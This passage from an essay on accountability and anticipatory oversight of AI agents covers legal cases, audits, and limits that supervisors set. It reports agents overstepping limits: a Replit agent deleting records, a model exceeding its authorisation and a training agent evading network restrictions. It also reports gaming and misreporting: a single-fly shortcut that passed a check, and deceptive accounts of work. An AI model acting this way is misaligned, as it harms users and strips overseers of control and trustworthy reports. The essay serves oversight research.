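The model's result depends mainly on the foreseeability bound, which strict liability does not impose. A court that requires a causal contribution but not foresight can assign all the responsibility to one person or company in the loop, which satisfies the other three axioms. Product liability law also takes into account a manufacturer's decision to sell the product, so it can apply to a provider whom the model excludes.

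Tibebu and Shemtaga say the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. This works only if sharing responsibility also changes the limit on each member's share. If a member's share still cannot exceed what that member foresaw, the total may still fall short of 1. Accepting a total below 1 raises the threshold. For a loop of two, for example, it rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if only half the responsibility needs to be assigned.

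Kiener avoids the problem by arguing that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's, so Carol and Dan can each be fully responsible for the same crash. Joint and several liability similarly lets a victim claim full compensation from any one of several defendants, though only once. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions, but leave the details to a later paper. The theorem therefore shows a problem with one way of dividing responsibility but doesn't rule out accountability for autonomous AI.

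### A jury divides the fault: *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

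McGee accepted that he had been at fault, but said he had trusted the car to brake. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had not monitored their attention well enough and had exaggerated what the system could do.

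In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

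These percentages reflect how badly the jury thought McGee and Tesla had each behaved, not how much each contributed to causing the crash. On the jury's findings, the crash would not have happened without both McGee's inattention and the defects in Tesla's product, so each was a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. In Florida, a defendant generally pays only its own percentage of the victims' losses. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer in the same position would owe the victims full compensation, though the Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

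The jury also assigned all the responsibility, which the foreseeability bound would not have allowed. The probability that this drive would kill someone was tiny for both McGee and Tesla, so their permitted shares would have added up to almost nothing. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have recognised and guarded against a kind of harm, rather than how probable that harm was. A reasonable person would clearly recognise that a distracted driver might hit someone.

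The jury also didn't need to know why the software failed to respond to the parked vehicle. It could judge Tesla by the decisions people made about where Autopilot would operate, what warnings it would give and how to advertise it. The plaintiffs still needed records, and they said that Tesla had failed to hand over crash data that their expert later recovered from the car. A company that controls the evidence can make accountability much harder even if its conduct is easy to understand.

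### OpenAI before an Australian parliamentary hearing

In 2026, OpenAI had to answer at an Australian parliamentary hearing for an AI agent's access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI was the actor and the hearing was the forum. Parliamentarians could question the company without first establishing which employee, if any, had caused the access.

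In such a case, a company can usually explain its own conduct, such as who gave the agent its task, what limits applied, when staff noticed and whom they told, but it may not be able to explain why the agent acted as it did. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators with access to the agents' written reasoning could still give only a probable motive.

The consequences of a hearing are also limited. An Australian parliamentary committee can demand evidence and publish its conclusions, but it cannot order a company to compensate anyone. Its power to summon witnesses has little practical effect on people who stay abroad. Like the ombudsmen Bovens describes, it depends on others, such as a regulator, a court or Parliament itself, to act on its findings. Bad publicity may make a company change its practices, but a patient whose records were exposed would have to claim compensation elsewhere.

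### Audits with and without legal force

Juries and parliaments usually ask questions after something has gone wrong. A regular independent audit could find a problem earlier, but it makes a company accountable only if the company has to cooperate and may face consequences.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026).

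For Bovens, accountability can rest on obligations that actors impose on themselves, including voluntary audits, and its consequences can be informal. The accord could therefore create some accountability, since a company that publicly broke its promise might lose customers or political support. But a company could withdraw when an audit became inconvenient. If the auditor reported only to the company's board, outsiders might never learn that it had found a problem.

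Illinois's SB 315 uses legislation to require independent audits. A legal duty gives officials grounds to act against a company that skips an audit or misleads its auditor, even if the company no longer supports audits. How well this works depends on the size of the penalty, the auditor's independence from the company that pays for the audit, and whether the state has staff who can understand the report. If the fine is small, a large AI company might pay it rather than undergo an honest audit that could delay a profitable release.

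## Setting limits before the AI acts

Audits, juries and parliamentary hearings mostly judge what people did before an AI system caused harm. When an agent takes thousands of actions a week, one of the most important things people do is decide beforehand what it may do. Some researchers therefore propose that supervisors control the conditions under which the agent acts instead of trying to check every action.

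### Meaningful human control

The proposal builds on the idea of meaningful human control, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. As Baum and colleagues summarise it, people have this control over a system if two conditions hold, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or operates the system to understand what it can do and to be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

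Tracking depends on what the system would have done if the reasons had been different. Suppose a research leader's agent declines a meeting at an hour when she is teaching. If it would have accepted had she been free, its behaviour tracks her reason. An agent that declines every meeting would also have declined this one without tracking her reason, so one correct result doesn't show that she has control.

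Neither condition requires a person to approve individual actions, and a routine signature satisfies neither.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish immediate reasons from distant ones. Immediate reasons concern the next action, such as braking now. Distant reasons include plans, values and the commitments that come with a job. A self-driving car can respond to every reason to slow down, merge or give way and still fail to follow its owner's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

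The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp adds that the system should respond to reasons that really count for or against an action, which may differ from what its user wants. The research leader might be glad if her agent kept students away, but as their supervisor she ought to see them. Baum and colleagues therefore use a person's roles to determine which reasons her agent should track.

Tracing is harder with an AI agent. The research leader knows what she owes her students but knows little about the model. The provider's engineers understand the model better but have never heard of her students. Baum and colleagues try to meet the condition by ensuring that someone has to answer for what the agent does. But the original condition also requires someone to understand the system, and having to answer for it doesn't give anyone that understanding.

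### Specify, run, inspect, revise

Baum and colleagues call their proposal anticipatory oversight. Their example is the research leader's secretary agent.

She begins by writing what they call a normative agenda. In it, she states the agent's purposes, such as answering routine messages and keeping her calendar workable, and which comes first if they conflict. She sets limits, for instance that the agent may schedule meetings but may not send confidential data outside the group. She lists considerations for cases that no rule settles, such as her commitment to her students. She also specifies when the agent must stop and ask her, such as when a request is unfamiliar or the stakes are high. She can test a draft on simulated correspondence before the agent handles real messages.

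The agenda cannot be a complete list of rules. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not if the journalist is also a long-standing collaborator. Whoever writes the agenda could add that exception, but others would remain. Baum and colleagues therefore want the agenda to contain reasons that the agent can weigh against each other. This is hard for current models. Baum and colleagues cite research in which language models did well on tidy ethical examples but struggled to spot the morally relevant details among many irrelevant ones.

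Baum and colleagues rely on three kinds of mechanism to make the agent follow the agenda when it runs: training that makes the model responsive to reasons, restrictions inside the agent on which tools it can use, and outside barriers such as sandboxes and monitoring software. If the email program holds back every confidential attachment until she approves it, the limit works even if the model misjudges the message. She no longer has to approve everything else the agent does.

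Afterwards she checks what the agent did. It declined several meetings that week, each for a good reason, such as a slot that was already taken. But most of the people it turned away were students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She had never told the agent to give students priority, and may not have realised she needed to. She revises the agenda and runs the agent again with the new version. She might review its work briefly every day, look for patterns once a month and rewrite the agenda when her job changes.

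### Four failures and who answers for them

Baum and colleagues identify four ways in which this process can break down. The examples in the table are partly invented.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | It doesn't mention that students take priority | The research leader |
| Translation | The system cannot turn the agenda into something the agent can use | It reduces "students usually come first" to a fixed rule without exceptions | The provider |
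| Compliance | The agent doesn't act as the agenda requires | It sends confidential data to an outsider despite a clear ban | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares what the agent did with the agenda | She skips the review, or the records are unreadable | The research leader if she skips it, the provider if the records are unreadable |

Harm can also occur without any of these failures. Kiener argues that the supervisor must still answer for it, but she may not deserve blame. Baum and colleagues would judge her by whether the agenda and her inspections were adequate for her role, and would not require her to have foreseen the particular message that caused the harm.

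These failures may be difficult to tell apart. If she wrote "protect unpublished work" and the agent sent a manuscript to a member of a grant panel, she will say the agent disobeyed, and the provider will say she should have specified who may see manuscripts. The same log could support both accounts, and the provider may control most of the other evidence.

Baum and colleagues think that writing the agenda could be part of a deployer's duties under Article 26 of the AI Act, while Article 14 would require the provider to make this kind of oversight possible. But a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider under Article 25, and it is unclear whether writing a detailed agenda could count as such a modification.

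Sometimes clearer instructions would hardly help. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, retells a case that Fortune reported. An entrepreneur building software with Replit's coding agent set limits and wrote the key ones in capital letters. The agent performed well enough for eight days, but on the ninth it deleted 1,206 records of executives. A technical block on deletion would probably have protected the records better than any wording.

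### When permitted steps add up to harm

An agent can also cause harm without breaking any rule. In another of Baum and colleagues' examples, the secretary agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to someone who asked for it and has a good reason to read it. The research leader might have allowed this if asked. But after half a dozen such messages, the manuscript has circulated more widely than her duty of confidentiality permits.

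She could easily miss this. Suppose the agent took 1,600 actions that week, forwarding the manuscript in six of them, and she reads a random sample of 50. Her sample has about a 17% chance of including at least one of the six, and about a 1% chance of including two or more, which she would probably need to suspect a pattern.

She could find all six by searching for every message with a manuscript attached, or by requiring the agent to ask after forwarding a manuscript twice. But she would first have to realise that manuscripts are a risk. Software could flag unusual patterns for her, but she would then depend on another system's judgement of what is unusual.

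Baum and colleagues accept that luck plays a part in this, because even a carefully written agenda may not cover the situations that arise. They also warn that agendas and inspection records can become paperwork that satisfies a regulator without changing what the agent does.

### What researchers saw in a fly laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, provides some evidence on how agents drift from their instructions. Passi and Singh observed biologists and computer scientists at a computational biology laboratory testing agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh describe a "goal-plan-execution gap", because an agent has to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and can go wrong at either step.

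In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's figures were close enough to the correct ones to pass the test, but when the researchers reviewed its work, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. The agent would have reported the same result even if the other flies had moved quite differently.

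The lead researcher also described an error that is harder to see. The programming language Python starts counting at zero, while MATLAB starts at one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label is one video frame away from the movement it describes. The code runs without an error message, and the graph still looks plausible.

He could quickly catch some other mistakes by checking a graph of a walking fly's leg movements. The left and right legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Passi and Singh recommend giving supervisors cues like this, which they can interpret in time to act, rather than everything the system records. However, the graph would look normal even if every label were one frame off.

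More detailed instructions might have prevented such errors, and the team debated how much to specify. With a short prompt, the agent had to choose more of the method itself, and in one small experiment it did slightly worse. A long prompt supplied intermediate steps and file conventions, but the agent then used more tokens and cost more to run. Spelling out every step also requires a scientist to do much of the work she wanted to delegate.

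The researchers caught the shortcut with the single fly because they knew the proper method and looked beyond the result. Inspection can require both, and the benefits agency would have no such method to check its five-year plan against. This fieldwork doesn't show how often agents drift, and the laboratory was testing the agents rather than relying on them.

Even simple tasks can produce more records than anyone wants to read. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to find the westernmost and easternmost American cities where presidents were born. Anticipatory oversight reduces how often a supervisor has to understand what an agent is doing, but when she inspects its work, it is just as hard to understand as before.

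### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A supervisor's limits are useful only if the agent respects them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and at times misreported what it had or had not done.

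Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the GPT-6.1 Astra model "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). An agent that exceeds its scope fails at compliance. If it also misreports its actions, it undermines inspection, because the supervisor may be comparing her agenda with a false account. She therefore needs records from software that the agent cannot alter.

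The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. An agent that has learned to get past obstacles may also try to get past a missing permission. So a more capable agent may need stricter limits than the one it replaces, even though its users will be tempted to relax them.

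Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra show how much results can depend on what a test measures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks insert malicious code into software that others use. Both findings can be true, since a model may keep to its limits in most work but break them more often in cyber tests. Neither result covers how the model behaves when handling correspondence, which the research leader would need to know.

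OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a provider can discover a compliance failure before its customers do. It is weaker evidence that customers can rely on providers to do this, because OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself.

Another incident at OpenAI, with a different model, shows that a limit requiring human intervention may not stop an agent quickly. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but Mint reports that the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. In that time, a secretary agent that handles 40 items an hour could deal with about a hundred. If the research leader may be asleep or teaching when an alert arrives, the agent should pause automatically until she responds.

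### Keeping decisions human

If people cannot set limits that an agent will follow, or cannot inspect what it does, they can delegate less to it. The benefits agency, for example, could let its AI system grant claims by itself and have the officer decide every claim that might be refused. She would have 2,400 minutes a week for 200 claims, or 12 minutes each, and nobody would lose their income unless a person had considered their case. She could also speak to claimants and explain her decisions in her own words.

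But human decisions are not always better. If the system is more accurate than the officer, some claimants would lose money because she decided without its advice. If she sees its proposal first, though, she may simply follow it. Wrong grants would also go through unchecked, and a claimant may suffer if the agency later demands back money he has already spent.

Reserving decisions for people also requires knowing which decisions matter. A refusal is easy to identify, but nobody decided to leave the research leader's students without supervision. That happened through many small decisions that she would have been happy to delegate.

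### Slowing down to the pace of review

An organisation can also limit an AI system's work to what people can review. Passi and Singh argue for deliberate friction, such as approvals and pauses at points where a user can still correct the agent. A pause also gives an organisation time to learn from one run before it starts the next. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions. Baum and colleagues go further and argue that people should not deploy high-risk agents until those agents can meet the requirements of anticipatory oversight.

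Waiting also harms people. If the benefits officer gave every claim eight minutes, she would decide 300 a week, and the other 700 claimants would have to wait, though they may be unable to pay their rent. The agency could hire more officers, but extra time or staff would not help with a strategy that none of them can understand.

Another objection is that competitors may carry on if one AI laboratory slows down. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that keeping humans in charge of their civilisation "will take more than a unilateral temporary pause". The objection is much weaker for an organisation that only uses AI. A hospital that postpones an unreliable agent, for example, protects its own patients whatever other hospitals do.

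### Accepting autonomy where errors are visible and reversible

The case for autonomy is strongest where people can check the outcome and undo mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes self-driving laboratories, which choose, run and analyse physical experiments within a defined field. King writes that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world doesn't try to deceive the experimenter as a business rival might. If a system wrongly predicts that a compound will kill a bacterium, the experiment reveals the error. If the laboratory's materials are harmless, requiring a person to approve each test could slow it down a lot without making it much safer.

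But King also warns that AI scientists could automate error and connect their reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. A sound experiment does little to prevent a bad analysis of its results. The agent that relied on a single fly passed a check on its final figures, so people would have to test a system on varied data and sometimes examine its method.

Precautions can also make an error reversible. An organisation can restore a deleted database if it has kept a copy that the agent cannot reach. Other errors differ in whether they can be undone at all. The research leader can move a meeting that her agent put on the wrong day, but if it sends a manuscript to the wrong person, she can't undo what that person has read. Small errors can also become harder to reverse as they accumulate; for example, a student can rearrange one missed supervision but can't make up a whole year of them.

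These options can be combined. The research leader could let her agent manage the calendar by itself, require it to get her approval for manuscripts, and answer her students herself. The benefits agency is less able to do this with its five-year plan, because the plan's main risk lies in a few large decisions that nobody there knows how to judge. It could have the system propose several plans and let people choose, though they might reject the best one because they don't understand it. It could also ask for a staged plan, in which each office first closes two days a week and keeps its lease and staff until the agency has seen what happens to claimants. That would cost more, and some effects might appear only after the offices had closed permanently.
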